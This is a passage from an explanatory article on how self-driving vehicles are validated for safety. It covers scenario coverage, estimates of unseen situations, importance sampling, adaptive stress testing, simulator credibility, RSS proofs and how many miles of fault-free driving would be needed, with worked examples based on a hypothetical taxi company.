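Yildiz and colleagues, from Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, automated the job in two stages. They first trained a large model that handles images and text to identify which of 68 types of conflict a scene contained, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. They used it to label 80,000 scenes, then trained a much smaller program, SCOUT, to reproduce those labels from data that the car's software had already computed. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the large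 model.

On 2,000 test scenes, SCOUT found 79 per cent of the labelled conflicts, and 82 per cent of the conflicts it reported were correct (both averaged over groups of conflict types). Its combined score was 0.80, just below the large model's 0.84. These scores partly measure how closely SCOUT's output matches another program's, because a mostly automated tool produced the reference labels, which Yildiz and colleagues call human. SCOUT also only marks each of the 68 conflict types as present or absent, so it cannot report a type that is not on the list.

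Mühlenstädt and Bause describe a traffic scene as a graph in which each road user is a node and lines connect vehicles that follow one another, travel side by side or approach from opposite directions. They drew 18 common patterns by hand and searched for them in 17,000 real scenes from six American cities and 2,050 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. The patterns covered 62 per cent of the road users, so more than a third fitted no pattern on the list.

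The comparison also exposed gaps in the simulated traffic. In 8.2 per cent of the real scenes, a vehicle pulled out of the lane at an intersection and revealed what was ahead of it, but this happened in only 0.3 per cent of the simulated scenes. Following and overtaking occurred together in 15.2 per cent of real scenes and 1.8 per cent of simulated ones. A company that relied on this simulated traffic would run thousands of tests with hardly any examples of situations its cars would meet every day. However, the result applies to one way of generating traffic, and better settings might close much of the gap.

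No single company records every kind of road and weather, so companies have a reason to share scenarios. Organisations already run separate scenario databases, including SafetyPool, StreetWise and ADScene, each with its own format and often limited to one region. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe how the European project SUNRISE built a common layer that lets a user search several databases at once. Its successor, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how well the results cover a given ODD, and a record of each search so that others can reconstruct it. If the taxi company has never driven near trams, it could use scenarios from a city with trams. But Op den Camp and de Gelder report no coverage results yet, and combining databases would add little if they all covered motorways in good weather.

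### Estimating what nobody has seen

Hauer and colleagues decide when a company can stop looking for new types of scenario by using the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get every item in a set at least once. They add one imagined undiscovered type, with a chosen probability, to the known types. Then they repeatedly simulate random draws to see how many it takes until every type has turned up. If the company has already collected more scenarios than that without meeting a new type, it can conclude that there is probably no undiscovered type that common.

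In one example, a company knows 45 types of motorway scenario and has collected 50,000 samples. To be 99 per cent sure of meeting a type that makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, it needs 46,561 samples, so it can stop collecting. To be equally sure of meeting a type that makes up 1 in 100,000, it needs 512,982 samples, so it has to continue.

A short calculation gives nearly the same answer. The chance of missing a type of probability p in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 1 per cent when np reaches 4.6, which takes about 46,000 draws if p is 1 in 10,000. The simulation matters when many of the known types are also rare. In another example, some known types are as rare as 1 in 10,000, and the company needs about 46,000 samples to be 95 per cent sure of seeing every type, even if the imagined new type makes up 1 in 1,000 scenarios. When the known types are more common,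 3,000 samples are enough.

Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that three of the four sets of frequencies in their paper are fictional. Their method also assumes that samples are independent, which ten scenes from the same traffic jam are not. The samples must also come from the places where the system will drive, since more driving on flat land is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. Similarly, the taxi company could collect half a million scenes in its old city without encountering a tram.

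The company also has to choose how rare a type of situation it is willing to miss. If five hundred taxis make twenty trips a day and meet ten situations on each trip, the fleet meets 100,000 situations a day. A type that makes up 1 in 100,000 would turn up about once a day, yet the company could have declared its list complete after 50,000 samples without seeing it. There may be many such types. If there were a thousand, they would make up 1 per cent of all situations together, and the company would probably have missed about six hundred of them.

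The Good-Turing estimate addresses this problem by estimating the combined probability of everything unseen, which statisticians call the missing mass. Alan Turing and Irving Good worked on it in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations.

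If the taxi company has recorded 10,000 situations in the new city, and 150 kinds occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next situation will be of a new kind is 150 / 10,000, or 1.5 per cent. This works because a recorded situation differs in kind from the other 9,999 only if it is the sole example of its kind, which is true of 150 of the 10,000. A situation picked at random from the record therefore has a 1.5 per cent chance of being new compared with all the others, and the next one should have about the same chance.

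At 1.5 per cent, a fleet that meets 100,000 situations a day would meet about 1,500 of kinds that the company has never recorded. Chance could move the estimate by a few tenths of a percentage point. Its systematic error is much smaller because, as *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) explains, that error shrinks in proportion to the number of observations.

The company can learn little from one recording of a situation about how the taxi will cope with it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the idea to kinds with too few examples, and lets the user decide how many are enough. If 80 kinds occurred exactly twice in the company's data, the combined probability of all kinds seen at most once is about (150 + 2 × 80) / 10,000, or 3.1 per cent. Ecologists use similar methods to count species, and can also estimate how many are missing. For the company's data, a formula that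 Anne Chao published in 1984 gives a minimum of 150² / (2 × 80), or about 140 unseen kinds.

The company can't learn from these figures which kinds are missing or whether they are dangerous. Most of the 1,500 daily surprises might be harmless, such as a dog in a pushchair. The estimate is most useful for deciding whether to keep recording. If another 10,000 situations lower it only from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent, many kinds are still unrecorded.

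### Complete according to whose list?

All these calculations depend on what counts as a kind of situation, which the testers decide. If they sort the 10,000 situations into twenty broad categories and each category appears hundreds of times, no kind occurs only once and the Good-Turing estimate is zero. If they instead record the same situations in so much detail that no two are alike, every kind occurs only once and the estimate is 100 per cent.

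Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, found this effect in real data. They trained a neural network to sort 9,841 traffic scenes from highD, a public collection of drone recordings of German motorways, into different numbers of categories. They applied the coupon-collector method with a hypothetical new category that made up 1 in 1,000 scenes and a required confidence of 95 per cent. With 64 categories they needed 3,853 scenes, so their data would count as complete, but with 253 categories they needed 35,773, far more than they had.

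Roßberg and colleagues say this contradicts Hauer and colleagues' earlier finding that the number of categories makes little difference. The two results conflict less than that suggests, because both depend on how rare the rarest category is, and finer sorting creates rarer categories. The figures are approximate, since the researchers ran fewer simulations than their method called for. They also selected roughly equal numbers of scenes in which a car kept its lane, moved left or moved right, so their frequencies are not those of ordinary traffic. Broad categories need less data but group dissimilar scenes together, and the researchers found no reliable way to choose the best number of categories.

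The study by de Gelder and colleagues shows that a set of scenarios can get a perfect coverage score and still leave situations out. They also used highD, extracting more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, with 18 tags for details such as the position and speed of nearby vehicles. Every category had at least ten examples with every tag, so coverage was 100 per cent. But when they checked the recordings moment by moment, about a quarter of the time fitted none of the ten categories, because there was no other vehicle nearby or none that behaved in a way the categories described.

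Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead brought this second measure to 100 per cent as well. That may be a sensible repair for ordinary motorway driving, but the new category would include both an empty lane and a lane with a fallen ladder in it. The ladder would not appear in the data, because highD tracks only cars and trucks.

The taxi company has the same problem with the bus that carries a life-size photograph of a crowd. The software cannot tell a real pedestrian from the people in the photograph. Its testers would file the scene under "passing a stopped bus", a category they have tested thousands of times. Every measure could be at 100 per cent, and the estimated number of unseen kinds of situation could be zero, while the hazard remained.

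Letting a computer find the categories helps only partly. Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to place similar scenes close together without using their 18 patterns, so that unusual scenes would stand out. But the network received only a few facts about each scene, such as the type and speed of each road user, the distances between them and whether they were at an intersection. Two scenes that differed only in the picture on the side of a bus would therefore give it identical inputs.

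The company can at least test how much its conclusion depends on the list. It can sort the same recordings in several ways and see whether they still count as complete, and it can have people watch a sample of the scenes that fit no category. It can also ask tram drivers, fire crews and wheelchair users to write their own lists before they see the company's. If each new list contains dangerous situations that the company missed, its own list is far from complete, even if its coverage figures are high.

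## How are rare and dangerous situations tested?

The taxi company now has a list of situations, but it cannot send real pedestrians out from behind buses to see what happens. It does most of its dangerous testing in simulation. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, divide this work into three tasks:

- Falsification means finding any sequence of events that makes the system fail.
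- Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failure that is most probable in real use.
- Failure probability estimation means working out how often the system will fail.

Engineers can repair a fault after finding one failure, but the approval authority also wants to know how often the taxi will hit someone. The number of collisions a search finds doesn't measure this, because fifty different collisions at bus stops might together happen once a week or once a century.

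### Why random simulation is too slow

The simplest way to estimate how often a system fails is to build a simulator in which pedestrians, rain and careless drivers appear as often as they do in real traffic, run it many times and count the failures. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo simulation.

If each run fails with probability r, then n runs produce about nr failures, and chance typically moves that count up or down by √(nr). The relative standard error, the typical error as a share of the true value, is therefore √(nr) / nr, or 1 / √(nr). To bring it down to 10 per cent, the company needs to see about 100 failures. If the taxi fails once in a million runs, that takes about 100 million runs.

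At one minute per run, a single computer would need 190 years, and a thousand computers would need ten weeks. The company would have to start again whenever it changed the software. The number of runs also grows in proportion to 1/r (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020, *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*), so a taxi that is ten times safer takes ten times as long to test.

### Making danger common, then correcting for it

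Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions common in the simulator and then corrects the result. Let p(x) be the probability of a situation x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulator. Let F(x) be 1 if the taxi fails in that situation and 0 if it copes. The true failure probability is the sum of p(x)F(x) over all situations, and multiplying and dividing by q(x) doesn't change it:

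P(failure) = Σ p(x) F(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × F(x)

The last expression is an average over situations drawn from the simulator. The testers can therefore draw n situations from q and calculate

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

A crash in a situation that the simulator produces a thousand times too often counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Suppose the taxi hits a pedestrian at a bus stop if, and only if, the pedestrian runs out and the road is icy. Each condition occurs independently in one pass in a thousand, so the taxi fails once in a million passes. The testers make each condition occur in half of the simulated passes. Both then occur in a quarter of them, and each resulting crash has a weight of (0.001 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.000004. The testers can expect 75 crashes in 300 runs, which gives an estimate of 75 × 0.000004 / 300, or one in a million.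 The relative standard error is 10 per cent. Reaching the same precision with the conditions at their natural rates would take about 100 million runs.

But the testers had to guess which conditions mattered. Suppose the taxi also fails to detect cyclists without lights, and 5 of every million passes involve one, so its true failure rate is 6 in a million. The testers didn't think of unlit cyclists and left them as rare in the simulator as they are on the road. In 300 runs, they have a 99.85 per cent chance of meeting none. They would still report one failure in a million, with an apparent error of 10 per cent.

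If an unlit cyclist did appear, the estimate could be even less accurate. A crash with neither ice nor a running pedestrian has a weight of about 4, which would push the estimate above 1 per cent, about 2,000 times too high. Over many repetitions, the rare overestimates and common underestimates average out to the right answer, but the company runs the test only once.

Arief and colleagues prove that when failures lie in two separate regions and testers concentrate on one, the estimated probability of failure can settle near the probability of that region alone, while the measured error looks acceptable. Owen (2018) warns in his lecture series on simulation methods, *Monte Carlo*, that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance, which makes the usual margin of error meaningless.

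Arief and colleagues address this by seeking an upper limit on the failure rate. They train a neural network to draw a boundary around the failures found so far, erring towards including safe cases, and then sample from every part of the enclosed region. The limit is guaranteed only if making a dangerous case more extreme never makes it safe. Walking speed in the earlier bus example breaks this condition, because the taxi hits a pedestrian who walks at 1 metre per second but misses one who walks at 1.5 or barely moves.

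### Searching for the likeliest failure

Engineers who want to find faults to fix can search for failures directly. Almost any car will crash in simulation if its surroundings are hostile enough, for instance if an oncoming driver swerves into its lane at the last moment, but engineers learn little about the car from such a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore looks for the most likely path to a failure.

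Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns to prefer those that earn a reward. Here the program controls the surroundings. At each step of the simulation it chooses the disturbances, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's next movement, and it collects a reward made up of three parts:

- At each step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total is highest for the most likely sequence.
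- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it pays a penalty equal to the distance by which the system avoided the failure, so near misses score better than wide ones.

Suppose the program finds two ways to make the taxi hit a pedestrian. In one, the pedestrian steps out at a normal pace (probability 0.1) and the camera misses them in three successive images (0.05 each time), which gives 0.1 × 0.05³, or about 1 in 80,000. In the other, the pedestrian sprints out and then turns back (0.001 for each action), which gives 1 in a million. The search ranks the camera failure higher because it is more likely, and it is also the one the engineers can fix.

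Lee and colleagues applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They received the software as a compiled program and couldn't inspect its internal workings. Their search controlled only the seeds for the simulator's random numbers, which was enough to steer the simulation towards near collisions and replay each one exactly. They reported their findings to the development team. They also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the system it replaces, and searched for encounters in which only the new system failed. The taxi company could compare two versions of its software in the same way to check whether an update had introduced new failures.

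Adaptive stress testing works on other systems too. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that it uncovered more failures, and more likely ones, than the methods they compared it with. Detailed simulators take a lot of computing power to run, so in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) searched a crude simulator first and used the failures found there to guide the search in a detailed one. This took far fewer steps in the detailed simulator.

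A search that finds no crashes doesn't prove that the system is safe. The company also can't use the probability of the most likely crash as its crash rate, because thousands of less likely crashes may add up to a larger risk.

### Training simulated traffic to cause crashes

Feng, Sun and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with importance sampling to estimate the total in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the simulated vehicles around an autonomous car to drive normally most of the time but to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, at selected moments and with a learned probability. They then weighted each crash by how likely the same sequence would be in normal traffic.

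Ordinary reinforcement learning fails to find dangerous situations because almost every moment of driving is safe, which leaves too few informative moments to learn from. Feng and colleagues deleted the safe moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, so they call their method dense. In a preliminary experiment limited to finding crashes, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps. The dense version learned to cause crashes, while the ordinary version made no progress.

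The main simulated test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane motorway. Estimating the crash rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million drives in normal traffic but 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. At a simulated roundabout copied from a real one in Germany, the number fell from 8.9 million to about 3,800. The reduction was smaller on 25-kilometre trips, where the trained traffic required about 940 times less driving.

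Feng and colleagues checked the method against 234 million drives in normal simulated traffic. The car crashed in 0.3 per cent of drives in the trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often as in normal traffic. After weighting, the crash rates, crash types, impact speeds and near misses agreed within the precision of the experiment. This is a stronger check than most such methods receive, although the crash rate implies that the 234 million normal drives contained only about 37 crashes, which leaves few of each type to compare. Another way of training the traffic made the car crash more often but underestimated the true rate, so more dangerous simulated traffic does not guarantee a better estimate.

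The researchers also tested a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two tracks in Michigan, while a computer added virtual vehicles around it. The estimates reached the required precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. With normal traffic, each track would have needed more than 20 million tests. That is too many to drive, so the evidence that the weighted results are correct comes mainly from the simulations. The virtual traffic tested the car's decisions more thoroughly than its sensors, because the sensors had no physical vehicles to detect.

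Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the results in normal simulated traffic, which may differ from real traffic. Their experiments varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather, roadworks or traffic signs. The taxi company could use the method to measure how well its cars handle aggressive drivers, but the method would need more data and further development to cover trams in the rain.

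### Edge cases written by language models

An edge case is a rare situation near the limits of what the system was designed for. All the methods above search among conditions that someone has already put into the simulator. Language models were trained on descriptions of many other situations, so they could suggest edge cases that nobody has listed, such as a fallen ladder or a carnival float.

Hodge and colleagues run their two language models on an ordinary laptop, which keeps costs low and confidential designs private. One model writes test scenarios from the safety requirements and descriptions of the robot and its surroundings, then revises each scenario in response to the other model's criticism. A simulator runs each scenario and measures how close the robot comes to failing. If the scenario exposes a weakness, the system writes similar ones, and otherwise it tries something new. It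 then groups the results to show which conditions tend to cause problems. Hodge and colleagues report that the system found more edge cases and hazards than the methods they compared it with.

Hodge and colleagues describe one system that rebuilds dangerous scenarios from crash reports and road diagrams, and another that looks for patterns in a vehicle's past failures and retrieves similar scenarios from a database. A third uses a language model to turn a written description of the operating conditions into scenarios for the CARLA driving simulator. A second language model corrects errors in the simulation code, although people may still have to make adjustments or replace missing objects.

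These systems find failures but don't measure how often they happen. A language model can generate a scenario with a child in fancy dress, but that isn't evidence of how many such children the taxi will meet. To estimate a crash rate from generated scenarios, the company would need to weight them by how often they occur in reality. The simulator also limits what the company can learn. Hodge and colleagues' system stores each scenario as a structured list of objects and positions, so a bus with a photograph of a crowd on its side might be recorded as just a bus. And if both language models were trained on similar text, the critic may miss the same things as the writer.

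### What makes a simulator credible

A simulator is credible for a given use if its results match those of real tests where a difference would matter. To check this, the company can run the same concrete scenario on a track and in the simulator, and compare when the taxi detects the pedestrian, when it brakes and where it stops. In the dry-road bus example, the taxi stops after 14.4 metres. If the pedestrian appears 20 metres ahead, a simulator that underestimates the stopping distance by one metre still predicts the right outcome. If the pedestrian appears 14 metres ahead, the same simulator predicts a pass when the real taxi would hit the pedestrian. The company therefore needs the most accurate comparisons near the boundary between passing and failing, which is also where search methods concentrate their tests.

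Sensors are hard to simulate. Many simulators save time by giving the driving software the exact position of every object, which leaves out the mistakes that a camera or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) would make. Others generate artificial images and laser readings, but need powerful computers to do so quickly enough.

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes problems in testing a self-driving golf cart. The engineers tested it in a fully virtual environment and on rollers in a laboratory, where printed panels stood in for cars and people. The lidar simulation ran so slowly that they could use only the part covering 15 degrees either side of straight ahead. The simulator also simulated only about 57 seconds of driving per minute, and the delay accumulated. A taxi at 40 km/h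 covers 33 metres in the missing three seconds. Timing also varied between runs, so when a result changed after a software update, the engineers couldn't assume that the update had caused it.

Three problems appeared in the laboratory but never in the virtual tests:

- The cart often failed to recognise the car printed on a panel. The image software frequently classified the whole panel as a bed.
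- After a single braking command, the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely.
- The lidar missed some obstacles in the camera's blind spot, which it was there to cover.

Bloomfield and colleagues traced these problems to the equipment and the surroundings, which behaved differently than they did in the simulation. But the laboratory was also unrealistic, because the panel had a lot of white space around the printed car and the researchers had scaled down distances to fit the room. Real cars on a real road might have caused fewer recognition errors, but perhaps also other problems that neither test revealed.

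The simulator also needs models of drivers and pedestrians that respond realistically to what the taxi does. If the company only replays a recorded drive and the taxi brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded driver behind will not react and will drive into it. The company needs to check these models against recordings, because simulated drivers who always give way make the taxi look safer than it is. Simulated drivers also need to perform each manoeuvre about as often as real drivers do, which they did not do in Mühlenstädt and Bause's comparison.

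### Tracks, roads and deliberate faults

Bloomfield and colleagues compare four kinds of test, which become more realistic but harder to control:

| Test | What is real | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully virtual | The driving software | Testers can stage crashes cheaply and without danger | Sensor data and timing may be unrealistic |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and the vehicle's own hardware | It exposes problems with the equipment | The surroundings are artificial |
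| Test track | The whole vehicle and a road surface | Braking and sensor data are real, with little risk to the public | Testers cannot repeat a test exactly |
| Public road | Everything | The vehicle meets situations nobody planned | Testers have no control, and other people share the risk |

On a track, the company can replace the pedestrian with a dummy on a moving platform, wet the road and measure whether the taxi really brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It might manage only a few dozen such tests in a day, so it makes sense to use them to check the simulator and confirm the worst failures found in simulation.

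Supervised road tests, in which a safety driver can take over, show how the taxi copes with the people and streets of the new city. But a careful safety driver takes over before anyone gets hurt, so engineers then have to work out what the taxi would have done. They usually rerun the situation in simulation, so a mistake in the simulator can affect the results of the road tests too. The review *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* nevertheless concludes that no other method can fully replace driving on real roads, and that every method for reducing this driving has substantial shortcomings or gaps.

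Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose, for example by blanking a camera, delaying a message or feeding false distances to the software. It tests the hazards that arise when parts fail, which normal driving rarely reveals. Engineers can do it in any of the four settings, and Bloomfield and colleagues' virtual environment could insert failures into the sensor data.

Fault injection can also show how severe a fault the system can tolerate. In the dry-road bus example with the pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the taxi stops with 5.6 metres to spare, a distance it covers in half a second at 40 km/h. It would therefore still stop in time if a camera fault delayed braking by 0.4 seconds, but would hit the pedestrian if the delay were 0.6 seconds. The company can inject increasingly long delays to confirm the limit, then check that the backup sensors take over within that time. These tests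 cover only the faults that the engineers think of injecting, and some real failures involve several parts at once.

### What a formal proof establishes

*System-level verification*, guidance from the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, expects most evidence about a whole system to come from tests. The alternative is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of the system can never break a stated rule. Unlike a test, a proof covers every case in the model, including those nobody thought to test.

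One well-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that engineers at the company Mobileye published in 2017. It includes a formula for the smallest safe gap behind another vehicle. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can while the taxi accelerates throughout its reaction time and then brakes only moderately:

gap = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2c

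Here v is the taxi's speed, t its reaction time, a its maximum acceleration during that time, and b the minimum braking it then applies. The vehicle ahead has speed u and maximum braking c. The first two terms give the distance the taxi covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the braking distance of the vehicle ahead. If the taxi keeps at least this gap and responds as the rule requires, it cannot run into the vehicle ahead, whatever that vehicle does within the stated limits.

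Suppose the taxi follows a bus, both at 40 km/h. The taxi reacts in half a second, accelerates by at most 2 metres per second squared and brakes by at least 6, while the bus brakes by at most 8. The safe gap is then 10.3 metres. If worn tyres reduce the taxi's braking to 4 metres per second squared, the safe gap rises to 16.4 metres. A taxi that still keeps 10.3 metres will hit the bus in an emergency stop. The proof is still correct, but it assumes the taxi brakes by at least 6 metres per second squared, so it no longer applies to that taxi.

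The company could choose more cautious values, but the taxi would leave such large gaps that other drivers would keep cutting in front of it. The formula also depends on an accurate measurement of the distance to the bus. In the golf cart tests, the distance measurements were inconsistent, particularly at close range, and the cart sometimes braked for an object that was a safe distance away. If the cart overestimated the distance instead, it would follow too closely while its software calculated that the gap was safe.

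The wider RSS rules cover crossing traffic, right of way and places where parked vehicles block the view. They are meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash, as long as other people behave within reasonable limits. If a pedestrian runs faster than the assumed maximum, the taxi may hit them without breaking a rule. The Law Commissions considered a similar fault-based standard in their review.

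Proving the same things about the taxi's complete software is much harder. Lee and colleagues note that exhaustive methods are hard to apply to large systems, so engineers often simplify the model or verify only part of the system. If an automatic prover finds no proof, engineers may still not know whether the rule holds. Corso and colleagues write that engineers can verify small neural networks, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large.

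Engineers can instead prove properties of a small program that checks the decisions of a large one. A simple checker based on RSS, for example, would reject any manoeuvre the taxi's neural networks proposed if the gap were too small. The company would then need evidence for each assumption behind the checker. It could measure braking on a track with worn tyres, compare the taxi's distance estimates with surveyed positions, and use road recordings to count how often people move faster or brake harder than the formula assumes.

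## How much trouble-free operation would show that a system is safe?

Simulations, track tests and proofs all depend on assumptions about real streets. The taxi company could avoid many of these assumptions by testing its cars on real streets until they had driven far enough without killing anyone. A formula gives the distance they would need to drive.

### The zero-failure formula

Suppose the taxis have a probability λ of killing someone in any given mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The chance that they drive n miles without a death is then about e^(−λn), the same formula as for missing a rare type of situation in n samples. A clean record is convincing only if a dangerous fleet would probably not have achieved it. If λ is the highest rate the authority will tolerate and C is the confidence it wants, the company must drive far enough that

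e^(−λn) = 1 − C, which gives n = −ln(1 − C) / λ

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The distance is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, divided by the rate per mile, 0.0000000109. It is about three times the average distance between deaths at that rate.

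"95 per cent confidence" means that a fleet exactly at the limit would have only a one in twenty chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. It doesn't mean that the taxis have a 95 per cent chance of being safe, which also depends on what else the company knows about them. Fleets with death rates well below the limit can easily fail this test. A fleet with half the maximum death rate would pass only 22 per cent of the time, and one with a tenth of the maximum would pass 74 per cent.

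The distance required depends heavily on the confidence level chosen. The company needs 422 million miles at 99 per cent confidence but only 64 million at 50 per cent. ISO 21448 contains the same formula but sets no required confidence level, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. Its example uses 67 per cent, which would require about 102 million miles.

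### What the formula assumes

The formula treats deaths as independent, but taxis that share software can fail together. If a fault made the whole fleet misread traffic lights in fog, several people could die within an hour. If deaths always came in threes, the same death rate would mean a third as many fatal events, so the company would need three times as many miles without a death, or about 825 million. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for clustering by giving the system a separate probability of failing again right after a failure.

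The taxi's software must also stay the same throughout. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test driving as evidence for a reliability claim only if one version did all of it. Five hundred taxis driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover about 9 million miles a month. If the company updated its software every month, no version would come close to 275 million miles.

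Finally, as with recorded situations, the test miles have to resemble the miles the taxis will drive in service.

### What happens if someone dies

A fleet can kill someone during the test and still be safer than human drivers. The authority can allow for this by setting a longer distance and permitting up to k deaths. If m is the number of deaths expected at the highest tolerable rate, the requirement becomes

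e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + mᵏ/k!) = 1 − C, with n = m / λ

| Deaths permitted | Deaths expected at the tolerated rate (m) | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |

Before it starts, the company has to choose the test's mileage and the number of deaths allowed. Suppose it plans for 275 million miles with no deaths, but one occurs and it extends the test to 435 million. A fleet whose true death rate is exactly at the limit could then pass with no deaths in 275 million miles or one in 435 million, so its chance of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent. Sequential tests let a company check its results as they come in, but it must fix the rules for stopping in advance.

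### From millions of miles to billions

Kalra and Paddock calculated how long such tests would take. They imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. They asked three questions about deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes, using American drivers' rates of 1.09, 77 and 190 per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
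|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs (95% confidence) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

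The second row is much larger than the first because measuring a rate requires counting failures, as in simulation. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 × √x on either side of a count of x deaths. For the estimate to be within 20 per cent, 1.96 / √x must equal 0.2, so the company has to wait for 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles.

In the third row, the fleet's true fatality rate is 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers, at 0.872 per 100 million miles. The test's power is the probability that it will detect this difference. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 5 billion miles would give a power of only 50 per cent, so a fleet that was truly better would fail the test half the time. Raising the power to 80 per cent takes 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5 per cent better, the test would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years.

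Kalra and Paddock admit that these distances are still too short, because the calculation assumes that the human death rate is known and fixed. The rate is an estimate, and it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. The test also gets longer if the system must be as safe as a careful and competent driver. If such drivers cause half as many deaths per mile as drivers in general, the company needs 550 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

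Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and need other kinds of evidence. Their estimate of how many years test driving would take assumes a fleet of 100 cars. In RAND's newspaper commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra pointed out that 10,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in about six weeks. But the company would then have put a large fleet on the road before it had this evidence.

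### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades earlier, with much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once every 10 billion hours. At the American death rate, human driving at an average of 25 miles an hour would cause one death about every 3.7 million hours.

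One copy of the flight system would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Ten thousand copies running together would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure would still be too few to estimate a failure rate.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined reliability growth models. Engineers using these models fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. Butler and Finelli applied one such model to test data from six programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed before a program met the target would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

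*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why fixing bugs improves reliability more slowly as testing continues. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures, and removing each one helps less. Fixing a bug can also introduce a worse one. In the paper's data from a command and control system, total test time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

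They also give a simple rule for someone who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t / (t + s), so it has an even chance of lasting another t hours. The system must therefore run for a billion hours without failing before that person can give it even odds of lasting a billion more.

Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, then use the result that most versions agree on. But Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which this improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Inputs that are difficult for one team tend to be difficult for the others too.

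The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini made this point looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), where they objected to readers who had credited them with a universal number. By then, cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers also had to trust the simulator and the program that judged the results.

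### Counting less serious events

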